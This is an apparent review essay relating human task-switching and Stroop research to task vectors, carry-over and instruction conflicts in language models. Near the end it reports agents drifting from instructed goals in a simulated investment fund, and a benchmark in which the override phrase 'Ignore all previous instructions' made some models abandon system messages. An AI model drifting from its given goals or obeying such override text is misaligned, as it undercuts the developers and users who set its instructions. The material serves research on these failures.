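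Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied problems for which they could calculate the right degree of uncertainty. In one, a small transformer was given a series of rolls from one of three biased dice and had to predict the next roll without being told which die had produced them.

The calculation is simpler with two dice, one of which is picked at random and rolled twice. The first die lands on six half the time and the second a sixth of the time. Each six is three times as probable with the first die, so after two sixes the odds are 9 to 1 that the first die was picked, a probability of 0.9.

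In the trained networks, the activation h was close to a weighted blend:

h ≈ μ + Σ βₖθₖ + ν

Here μ is the average activation at that position, θₖ is the task vector for die k, and ν represents the latest roll. The weights βₖ add up to 1. As the rolls accumulated, the weights closely tracked the correct probabilities of the three dice. When Yan and colleagues replaced them with random weights, the network's predictions moved towards the mixture the new weights implied. Gibson and colleagues likewise found that the task vectors in their network represented how probable each rule was.

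Evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of statements by one of three fictional personas. The weight on the correct persona rose from a third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This rise is consistent with an estimate that gradually becomes more confident, but they did not intervene on these weights and had no correct probabilities to compare them with. Their account also failed on one of their artificial problems, in which a network had to match brackets over long distances.

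Whether a mixture is appropriate depends on how the examples came about. Suppose a prompt has six examples of capitals and four of continents. If someone chose a task afresh for each example, a weight of about 0.6 on capitals makes sense. But if one task applies throughout and one example in a hundred is wrong in a way that fits the other task, the odds in favour of capitals are:

(0.99 / 0.01)² ≈ 9,800 to 1

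A model can learn such assumptions in training. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports that a transformer treated repeated instructions as one piece of evidence if its training data had always presented them as copies. When the training data included independent versions of an instruction, the number of different versions mattered.

### Conflicting examples of a single rule

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested prompts in which one rule was clearly better supported than the other. In one of their two tasks, a model had to work out from solved problems which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stood for, then use it in a new problem. The researchers changed the answer to one example to fit a different operation, such as multiplying the numbers when the symbol meant addition.

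Altering examples lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across the two tasks in four models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and by as much as 58 points in the arithmetic task. Accuracy fell even when seven of the eight examples were correct. Of the arithmetic answers that changed from right to wrong, 81 per cent in Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B followed the operation in the altered example. These models were applying the wrong rule to a new problem, so the conflict was not only between two particular answers.

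Probes detected both operations in the early and middle layers. The models' predictions formed only in the late layers, where both operations again received some probability. In one set of late-layer measurements, the correct operation had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. Without the altered example, the probabilities were 0.53 and zero.

Jiao and colleagues also located attention heads that seemed to contribute to the errors. Disabling five to ten of them improved accuracy by up to 11 per cent in relative terms, whereas disabling random heads lowered it slightly. The improvement was under 2 per cent in Qwen3-4B, so these heads can hardly account for most of that model's errors.

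The losses are too large for a well-calibrated mixture of the two rules to explain, so the models gave the altered example too much weight. Even if a model treated every example as a separate choice of rule, seven correct examples out of eight would justify a weight of only one eighth on the wrong operation, and the correct answer would remain the most likely. But the prompt contained evidence for both rules, so the experiment shows only that the models were poor at inferring which rule applied. It does not show that a second rule would still cause errors in a prompt that left no doubt.

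### When a second task causes interference

Interference is a loss of accuracy that remains when the required task is unambiguous. In Xiong and colleagues' formula, the required task should then have a weight of 1, and examples of another task should make no difference. If those examples still lower accuracy, the model may be giving weight to a task that the prompt has ruled out, in which case many of its errors should be correct answers to that task. Alternatively, the extra task may make the model worse at the required one, which could produce errors of any kind. The competition account describes only the first possibility.

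Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, come closest to such a test. They used arbitrary symbols to mark which task a model should do:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Swap | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |

The final query always included both symbols, so the model had to give the opposites and swap them. Across the 12 models and nine combinations of tasks, accuracy usually fell when more examples of the two simple tasks were added, even though these examples show what each symbol means and so should have helped. For Llama-13B, an early model from Meta, accuracy fell by 7.5 per cent on average when the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often did only one of the two tasks, and adding examples of opposites made them more likely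 to give the opposites without swapping them.

In a control experiment, Liu and colleagues marked the combined task with a pair of brackets in place of the two symbols. Adding more simple examples to the prompt now made little difference. The earlier loss therefore depended on the simple tasks sharing symbols with the combined one, not just on the prompt being longer.

The required task may have been less clear to the models than it is to a reader, which could explain why these results look like interference. The models had never seen the symbols used this way and had to learn their meaning from the prompt. The averages also include prompts with no examples of the combined task, in which a model had to guess that two symbols meant two steps. Each simple task is also a step in the combined one, so a model that stops after giving the opposites may have left the task unfinished, like a model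 that returns an arithmetic answer without doubling it. The attention patterns that Liu and colleagues examined hardly differed between simple and combined queries, which suggests that the models often failed to recognise the combined task.

Material in a prompt can also interfere when the task never changes. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which an early chat model, Vicuna-13B, answered questions about short stories. It answered every question correctly when each story had its own prompt, but only about 75 per cent when a prompt contained eight stories, even though each question still had one right answer. Since the task was always to answer questions about a story, the conflict was probably between the contents of the stories.

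A cleaner test would use familiar tasks and label every example. The probabilities of "Paris" in this table are invented, with the model assumed to name the right capital 98 per cent of the time when nothing interferes.

| What comes before "France" | Weights follow the evidence | Tasks interfere |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capitals, all labelled "capital" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Equal numbers of capitals and continents, no labels | 0.49 | 0.49 |
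| Capitals and continents, all labelled, with "France" labelled "capital" | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Capitals and past tenses of verbs, all labelled, with "France" labelled "capital" | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The labelled prompt with continents can distinguish the two explanations, but the prompt without labels can't, even though it produces the most errors. The labelled prompt with verbs is a control to test whether any extra examples would have the same effect.

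Even a drop to 0.80 might come from the frequent appearance of the word "Europe" in a prompt about continents, rather than from the task of naming continents. To rule that out, the researcher could replace the continent examples with ones that repeat the country's name, and ask for the capital of Singapore. Both tasks would then have the answer "Singapore", as on a congruent Stroop trial, so a fall in its probability couldn't come from a conflict between answers. The examples should include other countries that share a name with their capital, such as Luxembourg. Otherwise, the model might infer from the prompt that the two answers always differ.

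The distinction also matters for the JSON case. A model that has never learned whether developers outrank users may mix JSON and prose because it is uncertain which request to follow. The more reliably the model ranks the two when no other factor affects its choice, the less plausible it is that uncertainty explains its prose.

### Task vectors and human task sets

A task vector resembles a task set in some ways and differs in others.

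| Feature | Human task set | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | Settings for several mental processes | One activation that prompts later layers to do the task |
| Use on new material | Applies to any suitable stimulus | Applies to new queries, at least in simple tasks |
| Source | Often an instruction | Examples or an instruction, through partly different attention heads |
| Timing | Can be ready before the stimulus | Forms mainly just before the answer |
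| Two at once | May compete, though psychologists disagree | Can blend, with probability spread over both answers |

The most important similarity between task vectors and human task sets is that both apply to new material. A vector extracted with "Plum" as the input also works for "Corn", so, like a task set, it is more than a link between one stimulus and one response.

But a vector does much less than a task set, and seems to act more like a cue that starts the processing for a task. Hendel and colleagues did not establish how the later layers use the vector. Two tasks could share most of the processing in those layers even if their vectors are completely different.

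The timing also differs. People can prepare for a task before the stimulus arrives, but the vectors that Li and colleagues could transfer formed after the model had processed the query, when it was about to answer. The model carried information about which task it was doing before that, so it may prepare in a way that these experiments cannot detect. It can also attend to the examples again at every step, which a person usually can't do. Whether a task still affects the output after the prompt has moved on to another one is a separate question, closer to the human switch cost.

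The blending of vectors is the weakest part of the analogy. If task conflict inhibited every response, as in Kalanthroff and colleagues' model, a prompt with two equally active tasks should lower the probability of both tasks' answers. Xiong and colleagues found little sign of this. In an experiment that mixed copying numbers with adding them, almost all the probability stayed on the answers to the tasks in the prompt. Much more probability went to other answers when the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, but the models seemed to find the last letter difficult anyway. To separate that difficulty from inhibition, a researcher would have to give the models the same words with examples of only one task.

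## Carry-over from an earlier task

A task can also interfere with another after it has ended. People who alternate between two judgements about digits, for example, pay a switch cost when the judgement changes. In a typical experiment, a coloured cue tells them which one to make, and researchers calculate the cost as:

switch cost = response time after a change of task − response time after a repetition

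The same subtraction works for error rates. People see the same digits and press the same keys on both kinds of trial, so the difference in performance depends on the task they did before.

### Explanations of the switch cost

On the *reconfiguration* account, which goes back to Rogers and Monsell, people have to set up the new task before they can do it, and the switch cost is the time this takes. When the task repeats, the settings are already in place.

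In 1994, Alan Allport and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the switch cost, *task-set inertia*, in which the previous task set stays active for a while and competes with the new one. Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026), in *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, add that the new task may still be inhibited because people had to ignore it on the previous trial. Of the explanations for the switch cost, task-set inertia is the closest to the competition account of language models.

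A third possibility is that people remember particular trials. Suppose someone presses the left key because 7 is odd, then has to judge whether 7 is larger than 5, which requires the right key. Seeing the 7 again brings back the memory of pressing left. When the task repeats, the same digit always needs the same key, so the memory helps. *An Episodic Model of Task Switching Effects* (Schmidt, Liefooghe and De Houwer, 2020) describes a neural network that stores every trial as a separate memory and retrieves memories by similarity. The network produced switch costs mainly through repetitions of digits, cues and keys.

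If each task has only one cue, such as blue for "odd or even", the cue can repeat only when the task does. People process a repeated cue faster, which adds to the measured switch cost. Researchers can remove this advantage by giving each task two cues, so that the cue changes even when the task doesn't, but part of the switch cost remains. Schmidt and colleagues accept that repeated features did not explain the whole cost in their human data either.

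The explanations are compatible, and the switch cost may have several sources. *Disentangling task-selection failures from task-execution failures in task switching* reports some consensus that carry-over from the previous task set causes at least part of it.

### Testing the explanations in people

The switch cost remains even when people have practised the tasks and know well in advance which is next. If it were only the time needed to set up a task, preparing early should eliminate it. Supporters of reconfiguration can reply that people cannot finish setting up a task until they see the stimulus.

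Time is also a problem for inertia, because fading activation should interfere less after a longer gap. Hirsch and colleagues gave 44 people two tasks in close succession, with the second stimulus 0.05 to 2 seconds after the first. The switch cost did not change with the interval. Either the carry-over did not fade, or it faded too slowly to detect within two seconds. Allport and colleagues had found that the effects of an earlier task lasted over several blocks of trials, which fits slow fading better.

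More distinctively, inertia predicts a larger switch cost for the easier of two tasks. Reading a word is easier than naming its ink colour, yet people usually show a larger switch cost when they go back to reading. Bilingual people likewise find it harder to switch into their stronger language. This is odd if the switch cost is the time needed to set up a task, since the easier task should be quicker to set up. Inertia explains it well because people have to strengthen colour naming and suppress reading to name colours, and both adjustments persist into the next trial.

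The pattern is less reliable than this explanation suggests. *The Role of Task-Related Learned Representations in Explaining Asymmetries in Task Switching* (Barutchu, Becker and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which Yeung and Monsell made the word and the colour easier to separate. They printed the word in black on a coloured rectangle and showed it slightly after the rectangle. Switching to colour naming then impaired performance more than switching to reading.

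Barutchu and colleagues also found the asymmetry when the task did not change. They showed 26 people additions and subtractions and asked them either to check the answer or to report whether the sign was a plus or a minus.

| Task | Cost of changing to plus | Cost of changing to minus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Check the answer | 56 ms | 26 ms |
| Report the sign | 33 ms | 10 ms |

People who reported the sign had the same task on every trial, and the two signs were equally easy to identify. The researchers suggest that people have learned to associate the minus sign with harder problems. Whatever the reason, a larger drop in performance when returning to something easy is not enough to show that a task set has persisted.

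*Backward inhibition* is a more surprising effect, in which people are usually slower to return to a task they left recently. Ulrich Mayr and Steven Keele found in 2000 that people are usually slower on the final task in the sequence A, B, A than in C, B, A, although both end with the same switch from B to A. Apparently they suppress A in order to do B, and the suppression has not yet worn off when they return to A. If A were still partly active instead, the first sequence should be easier.

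Two later findings fit this explanation. Stronger tasks should need more suppression, and *Task Dominance Determines Backward Inhibition in Task Switching* found a slowdown of 40 ms for the dominant task and 14 and 18 ms for the other two. The difference was reliable only after adjusting for how fast people did each task. *Investigating task preparation and task performance as triggers of the backward inhibition effect* found that people were 33 ms slower to return to A after doing B, but not after only seeing the cue for B. Preparing for B was apparently not enough to make them suppress A.

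Memory for particular trials could produce the same cost. The cue for A might remind people of the last A trial, which usually had a different stimulus and answer. *N-2 Repetition Costs in Task Switching* (Schuch and Keppler, 2022) tested this by having people categorise faces in three ways. People were slower and less accurate when the face and answer differed from those on the last trial of the same task, so such memories interfere. But the mismatch did not reliably change the cost of the ABA sequence.

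Schuch and Keppler also looked at how long ago people had last done the task. Average response times fell steadily from 914 ms when it was two trials back to 862 ms when it was more than five trials back. Fading inhibition would have this effect. Fading memories should help performance after a mismatch but hurt it after a match, and the data showed no clear sign of that. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and in the same experiment people made fewer errors on ABA sequences, whereas inhibition predicts more.

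Response times show only the result of any carry-over. Evans, Herron and Wilding (2015), in *Direct Real-Time Neural Evidence for Task-Set Inertia*, looked for signs of the earlier task in the brain's electrical activity. Their 32 participants first saw words on the left or right of a screen. They then switched every two trials between a memory task, in which they recalled where each word had been, and a perceptual task, in which they reported whether a word had just appeared at the top, middle or bottom.

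When people recollect something about a word, electrical activity over the left rear of the scalp becomes more positive about 500 to 800 ms after the word appears. Whether a word was old or new was irrelevant to the perceptual task, but on the first perceptual trial after a switch from the memory task, this signal was 1.65 microvolts larger for old words than for new ones. By the second trial the difference was 0.85 microvolts and no longer significant. If old words brought back memories by themselves, they should have done so equally on both trials, so something about the memory task had apparently carried over, even though the cue for the new task came 2.3 seconds before the word.

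People whose signal fell more between the two trials also tended to have larger switch costs, with a correlation of 0.45. Evans and colleagues conclude that the carry-over helps cause the switch cost, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that carry-over occurs. A correlation among 32 people is limited support, particularly because the measure divides the first-trial signal by a second-trial signal that was small and uncertain.

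### How carry-over could arise in a transformer

A transformer can carry over an earlier task without inertia. The earlier part of a conversation remains in the prompt, and the model can draw on it through attention whenever it produces a token. Each attention head gives every available position a score s and converts the scores into weights:

weight on position i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Elapsed time does not appear in this formula. If a user returns after a month, the model calculates the same weights as it would have after a second. The weights do depend on the amount of other text. Suppose exp(s) is 50 for the current instruction and 1 for each earlier token. The instruction then receives half of the weight if there are 50 earlier tokens and a tenth if there are 450. Real heads can score irrelevant text much lower than this, and training can teach them to favour recent text, but the formula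 has no built-in decay for earlier text.

This makes a transformer more like Schmidt and colleagues' network than like a person with a persisting task set. Their network also keeps separate records of earlier events, retrieves them by similarity and divides a limited total among them. Unlike in a transformer, retrieval weakens the network's older memories, so recent ones have more influence.

In the JSON example, a conversation might already contain twenty replies in prose when the developer's software first needs JSON. A model that learns from examples in its prompt may follow those replies and keep answering in prose. The earlier task doesn't have to remain active between messages, because the model can reconstruct it from the text. A model could still learn to suppress an earlier task, but carry-over alone is not evidence that it does.

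### Changing tasks within a prompt

*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from an early experiment on conversations. The researchers filled a conversation with six requests for one task and their correct answers, then asked a question from another task. They compared accuracy on that question with and without the preceding conversation. The table gives the relative change in accuracy for multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra.

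| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summarising news | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
| Answering questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |
| More algebra questions | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |

Most task switches lowered accuracy in the four models, all of which are now very old, though GPT-3.5's loss after news summaries was smaller than its margin of error. When the final question was about the sentiment of a film review, nearly all the changes in accuracy were under 3 per cent.

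A human switch cost is also measured differently, by comparing a change of task with a repetition rather than with an empty conversation. Mistral improved by 12 per cent after film reviews but by 33 per cent after algebra questions, so by the human definition it had a switch cost even though the film reviews helped. But six solved algebra problems may also teach a model some algebra, whereas repeating a task in a human experiment, such as judging whether numbers are odd, is not supposed to teach participants how to do it.

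Gupta and colleagues also measured how much the conversation changed the model's confidence in the answer it gave without one:

τ = average of log [P(answer without the conversation) / P(same answer with the conversation)]

A positive τ means the conversation made the original answer less likely. For Llama 2 on algebra, τ was between 5 and 10 after the other tasks but about 32 after more algebra. Competition between different tasks does not easily explain why the effect was largest when the task stayed the same. The researchers found only a weak relationship between how different two tasks were and how much accuracy fell.

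*When Context Sticks* used a setting simple enough to measure carry-over precisely. The researchers trained small transformers to work out a function from examples. Some functions were linear, and others were quadratic, using the squares of the inputs. Each training sequence contained only one function. In testing, a sequence began with up to 20 linear examples, switched without warning to up to 20 quadratic ones, and ended with a quadratic problem.

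More linear examples generally increased errors on the quadratic problem, while more quadratic examples reduced them, with each additional one helping less. The same happened when the order was reversed. With very few quadratic examples, though, a small number of linear ones could improve the best model's prediction. The researchers suspect that the linear examples steered the model towards functions with smaller coefficients.

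Recovery also depended on training. Models that learned linear functions first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest on quadratic problems, while models that saw the two kinds in random order recovered least. The first group did worse after a switch to linear functions. Those models had partly forgotten linear functions by the end of training and could have done worse on them without any switch, so the difference may not reflect the asymmetry found in humans.

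The models had no label marking the change of function and no sign from training that it could change, so it was reasonable for them to treat all the examples as evidence about one function. The experiment measures how slowly they abandoned that inference. This is closer to the uncertainty in mixed prompts than to the interference a person experiences from an old task while knowing the new one.

Card-sorting tests have the same ambiguity. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 120 people and five models match cards by colour, shape or number for 64 rounds. Players were told only whether each match was correct, not the rule. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changed without notice. A *perseverative error* is a match that follows the old rule after the change.

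Four of the five models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people and the fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, did the opposite. This could suggest that models get stuck on old rules. But the four models also made more correct matches than people did, and even a perfect player has to make one perseverative error after each change, because that error is how the player finds out. Two rules then remain. If the player picks one at random and each rule points to a different card, the expected errors per change are:

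perseverative = 1

other = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

A perfect player would therefore make twice as many perseverative errors as other errors. The models' pattern may only mean that they made few careless mistakes. A better measure of carry-over would be how often a player keeps using the old rule after the first error.

### Interference between old and new information

Psychologists distinguish two directions of interference in memory. In *proactive interference*, earlier information disrupts memory for later information, as when someone with a new telephone number gives out the old one. *Retroactive interference* is the reverse, as when learning the new number makes someone forget the old one.

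*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared how well 39 models recall original and updated values. A prompt assigned a value to each of 46 categories, such as "impressionism" to "visual art", then kept replacing the values in mixed order. The model had to give either the first value in each category or the latest, and both questions used the same prompts.

With 50 values per category, the models recalled the first value 96 per cent of the time on average. With 300, they recalled the first value about 25 per cent of the time and the latest 3 per cent. Every model scored higher overall on first values than on the latest ones, so earlier items disrupted later ones more than the reverse. In people, new information usually disrupts old information more, although this depends on the type of test and how well people learned the earlier material.

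Chattaraj and Raj did not give people this test, which would have been impractical because each person would have to read 13,800 pairs (300 values in each of 46 categories). The gap between scores for the first and latest values varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score for first values, 186.4, but scored only 22.0 for the latest. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3, so transformers do not inevitably have a strong preference for early information.

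When models failed to give the latest value, they gave another value from the same category 56 per cent of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they gave no value. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens gain influence because every later position can attend to them, but they describe this explanation as post hoc and did not examine the models' attention.

This is a conflict between particular answers, because the model's task of reporting a value never changes. It corresponds to informational conflict in the Stroop task. But it shows that a model can answer from old material even when the prompt clearly specifies which material counts.

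*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) used an earlier version of the test, which asked only for the latest value. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of updates rose. Going from 10 updates to 100 therefore lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000 would, unless accuracy reached zero first. In earlier experiments with people, the interference levelled off after a certain number of updates.

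Wang and Sun then inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category. People can use such instructions to reduce interference, but this one improved the models' accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and many of their errors were now values from just before the instruction. Asking models to work out where the answer would be didn't help either. They correctly said the answer was at the end, then often gave an older value. This resembles goal neglect, in which people can state an instruction but don't act on it.

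The researchers got much better results by inserting a mock exchange in which the user asks for the current values, the assistant gives invented answers, and the user announces a new set of updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it had after 30 to 45 without it. The old values were still in the prompt, so the model must have been able to give them less weight. It apparently responded more to the structure of the conversation than to being told to forget. But a new message does not always prevent carry-over, since the final question in Gupta and colleagues' conversations also came in its own message.

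Interference from old values can't fully explain these results. In another experiment, Wang and Sun changed only how many categories the model had to report, keeping the prompt length and number of updates constant. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5 per cent with all 46. The number of outdated values in the prompt was the same in both cases, so much of the difficulty came from having to report many answers. Wang and Sun also found that larger models resisted proactive interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no reliable relationship between size and resistance in a set that included many proprietary models whose sizes they had to estimate.

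### Goal drift in agents

An agent that works for hours builds up a long record of its own actions. *Goal drift* is its tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift in a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, the system prompt gave the agent a lasting goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies it invested in, but told it to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to notice when the fund reached that size and then switch to the lasting goal.

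The researchers measured drift as a difference from a control run without the temporary goal:

drift = share of budget spent on the right stocks in the control run − share in the test run

If the agent spent 80 per cent of its budget on low-emission stocks in the control run and 60 per cent in the test run, the drift was 0.2. A second score measured whether the agent failed to sell the stocks it had bought for profit. The system prompt explicitly told it to sell them, so keeping them was hard to explain as a different reading of the goal.

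All four agents drifted more when the profit phase had lasted longer, though by very different amounts. A longer phase puts more text between the instruction and the decision. It also adds more examples of buying high-emission stocks, which the agent may imitate. Arike and colleagues ran further experiments to separate these two effects. They found evidence that imitation contributes to drift and that agents become more prone to imitation as the context grows. Distance may therefore matter indirectly, by making the agent more likely to copy its earlier actions.

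A fixed unintended goal explains some of these results less well. When messages argued for a competing goal, agents drifted from profit towards lower emissions as well as the reverse. An agent with a fixed unintended goal of profit should not have drifted away from it so readily. Stating the goal more strongly in the system prompt greatly reduced the drift, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

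Research from 2026 found that agents also adopt drift that appears in a weaker agent's history. These agents had not made the earlier trades themselves, so the drift could not have carried over from making them, and the record alone was enough to produce it. The record may have served as a set of examples to copy, or as evidence that whoever runs the fund accepts such trades. In the second case, the drift would be a mistaken inference about what the agent should do, rather than a failure to do what it knew it should.

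### Human signatures in models

The resemblance between models and people is closest for the basic switch cost and weakest for memory.

| Finding in people | Language models |
|---|---|
| Performance falls just after a change of task | Found for some pairs of tasks, while other changes helped |
| The cost survives a long preparation time | No direct equivalent, because a pause changes nothing |
| Returning to the easier task usually costs more | Untested with a suitable baseline |
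| ABA sequences are slower than CBA sequences | Untested |
| In card sorting, other errors outnumber perseverative ones | Reversed in four of five models, as in a perfect player |
| New information usually disrupts old information more | Reversed in all 39 models |
| Proactive interference levels off | Not found in the models tested |

People have more trouble switching back to an easier task than switching to a harder one, and it would be fairly simple to test whether models do too. A researcher could ask a model for the sentiment of some texts and, as the harder task, the opposite sentiment of others, with every request clearly labelled. If models resemble people, giving opposites first should interfere more with giving the ordinary sentiment than the other way round. If a model only copies examples, the result should be reversed, because ordinary sentiment is better practised and so harder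 to disturb. The researcher would have to compare performance after each switch with performance when the same task is repeated, using log-probabilities because a capable model might make no errors on either task.

Backward inhibition would be more informative, because it is hard to produce by copying. Suppose tasks A, B and C are naming a country's capital, continent and currency. One conversation contains the tasks in the order C, A, B and another in the order A, C, B, and both end with a new request for a capital. The examples and the final switch from B to A are the same in both, so the conversations differ only in how recently the model did A. If attention favours recent examples, the correct capital should be at least as likely after the first order as after the second. If the model suppresses a task when it moves to another, as people seem to, the correct capital should be less likely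 after the first order. The researcher would then have to check that the lost probability had not gone to the capital from the previous A request, since retrieving that earlier answer could look like inhibition in a model, as it could in people.

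## How models settle conflicting instructions, and what steering shows

Carry-over from an earlier trial can also improve performance. People who have just named the ink colour of a mismatched word usually do better on the next mismatched word than people who have just seen a matching one. Gabriele Gratton, Michael Coles and Emanuel Donchin reported this effect in the flanker task in 1992. According to *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects*, researchers have since found it in many other tasks, including Stroop tasks with words, numbers and faces.

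In 2001, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues explained the effect with a theory of *conflict monitoring*. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* describes how it works:

1. On an incongruent trial, the ink and the word activate competing responses, such as "blue" and "red".
2. A monitoring system in the anterior cingulate cortex detects that both responses are active.
3. It sends a signal to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, which increases control.
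4. The extra control favours the ink on the next trial, so the word interferes less.

Congruent trials produce little conflict, so people exert less control on the next trial. For example, a mismatched word might slow someone by 100 ms after a congruent trial but only 70 ms after an incongruent one.

The theory does not explain exactly how control favours the relevant feature, and researchers disagree about whether the anterior cingulate cortex detects conflict or something else, such as the likelihood of an error. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* cites several studies as evidence against the region's role in monitoring conflict. Memory for the previous trial could also produce the effect. *Sequential modulations of the Simon effect depend on episodic retrieval* argues this for a task in which people must ignore where a stimulus appears. Still, *The role of temporal predictability for early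 attentional adjustments after conflict* describes conflict monitoring as traditionally the most accepted explanation.

### Adaptation after conflict in vision-language models

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* tested 13 models on images containing two coloured words. The models had to name both ink colours in order, so the second word served as the next trial. When the second word didn't match its ink colour, 12 of the 13 models assigned a higher probability to the correct colour if the first word was mismatched too. The exception was a 72-billion-parameter model that made no errors in any condition, so the task was probably too easy for it.

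The two words never shared a colour, either as word or as ink, so memory for a particular colour cannot explain the result. But the first answer gives the model an example of the task. Answering "red" to the word "red" in red ink is correct for both reading and colour naming, whereas answering "blue" to "red" in blue ink shows that the task is to name the ink colour. A model that learns from its context would therefore do better on the second word after a conflicting first word, even without monitoring conflict. The study acknowledges that conflict may have clarified the task.

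A better test would start with a different kind of conflict, such as flanker arrows, which would not show the model that ink matters more than words.

The study also looked for the features involved in InternVL 3.5 4B, one of the smaller models. A *feature* here is a pattern within the activations that a separate network has learned to pick out, ideally one that stands for a single thing. One group of features was more active when both words were mismatched than when only the second was. Setting these features to zero greatly increased errors on mismatched second words:

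| First word | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matching | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Mismatched | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Removing the features had little effect on matching second words, so the features seem to help the model deal with conflict. But they do not explain the adaptation, because a mismatched first word still helped after the removal, by 38 percentage points compared with 15 before. The model also sometimes wrote "ink" in place of the second colour, which it had never done before, so the removal may have disrupted something more general.

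### Which instruction wins

The benchmark from Balp-Straffon and colleagues tests conflicts between instructions instead of colours. They presented each of their 41 pairs of instructions in four ways:

- one instruction in the system message and only a question from the user
- one instruction in the user's message and no system message
- opposing instructions in the two messages
- both instructions in the user's message

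Every conflict was run both ways round, so that a model's general preference for prose over JSON would not look like greater respect for one role. Each model received 114,800 prompts, using 50 questions and, for conflicts between messages, 25 combinations of wording.

The models nearly always followed an instruction that had no rival, but when the two messages conflicted, the proportion of replies that followed the system instruction ranged from 0.10 to 0.96. To find out how much the system message itself contributed, Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared this with the control in which both instructions were in the user's message:

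effect of the system message = compliance when the instruction is in the system message − compliance when it comes first in the user's message

| Model | Effect of the system message |
|---|---:|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

Three models were less likely to follow an instruction when it was in the system message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call these models anti-hierarchy, but the models may not be treating the system message as less important. Moving an instruction to another message also changes its position relative to the rest of the prompt, and that could explain the difference.

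*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how much position matters in 14 open models. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed one of them. When the same instructions were in separate messages, the figure was 23 to 63 per cent. Neither was a system instruction. A system instruction could therefore be followed less often than the one-message control predicts simply because it has lost the advantage of coming first within a message.

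Laddha and colleagues also moved a developer's policy from the system message to a labelled user message, keeping its wording and its place before the competing instruction. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy over the competing instruction less often when the policy was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points, with and without written reasoning. However, the system message also contained the tool definitions, which may have drawn attention away from the policy. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, the system message did not have this disadvantage.

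The effect of wording depended on the model. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' benchmark, a user message that began "Ignore all previous instructions" reduced compliance with the system message to 2 per cent or less in both Llama models. The three models with a clearly positive system effect had no comparable drop. A more forceful system message raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b but barely changed it in Llama-3.1-8B.

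Models can also detect a conflict without settling it correctly. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the conflict in 34 per cent of its replies, although putting an instruction in the system message hardly made the model more likely to follow it. Gemma-4-31B mentioned the conflict in only 4 per cent, yet it was the model that the system message influenced most. In Botvinick's theory, detecting a conflict leads to more control, but mentioning one evidently doesn't have that effect in these models.

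### Reading the outcome from the activations

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the reply would follow the system or the user. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.50.

Much of this was predictable without looking inside the model. A classifier that knew only which instructions conflicted, how they were worded and which message contained each one reached 0.80. The remaining 17 points suggest that the activations contain additional information about the outcome. The gap was 20 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 16 in gpt-oss-20b.

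But the comparison may exaggerate this extra information. Suppose a model always writes prose when the choice is between prose and JSON. It then follows whichever of the system or the user asks for prose. To predict which one it follows, a classifier has to combine the type of conflict with the order of the instructions. The surface classifier only added a separate contribution from each, so it could not learn such combinations. A fairer baseline would include them.

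The probes also generalised poorly from one category of instruction to another. In Qwen2.5-7B, they averaged 0.68 when tested on the category they were trained on and 0.50 on others, no better than guessing. In gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56. The activations therefore seem to contain mostly separate signals for different kinds of conflict, with little sign of a general signal for whether the model will follow the system's instruction or the user's.

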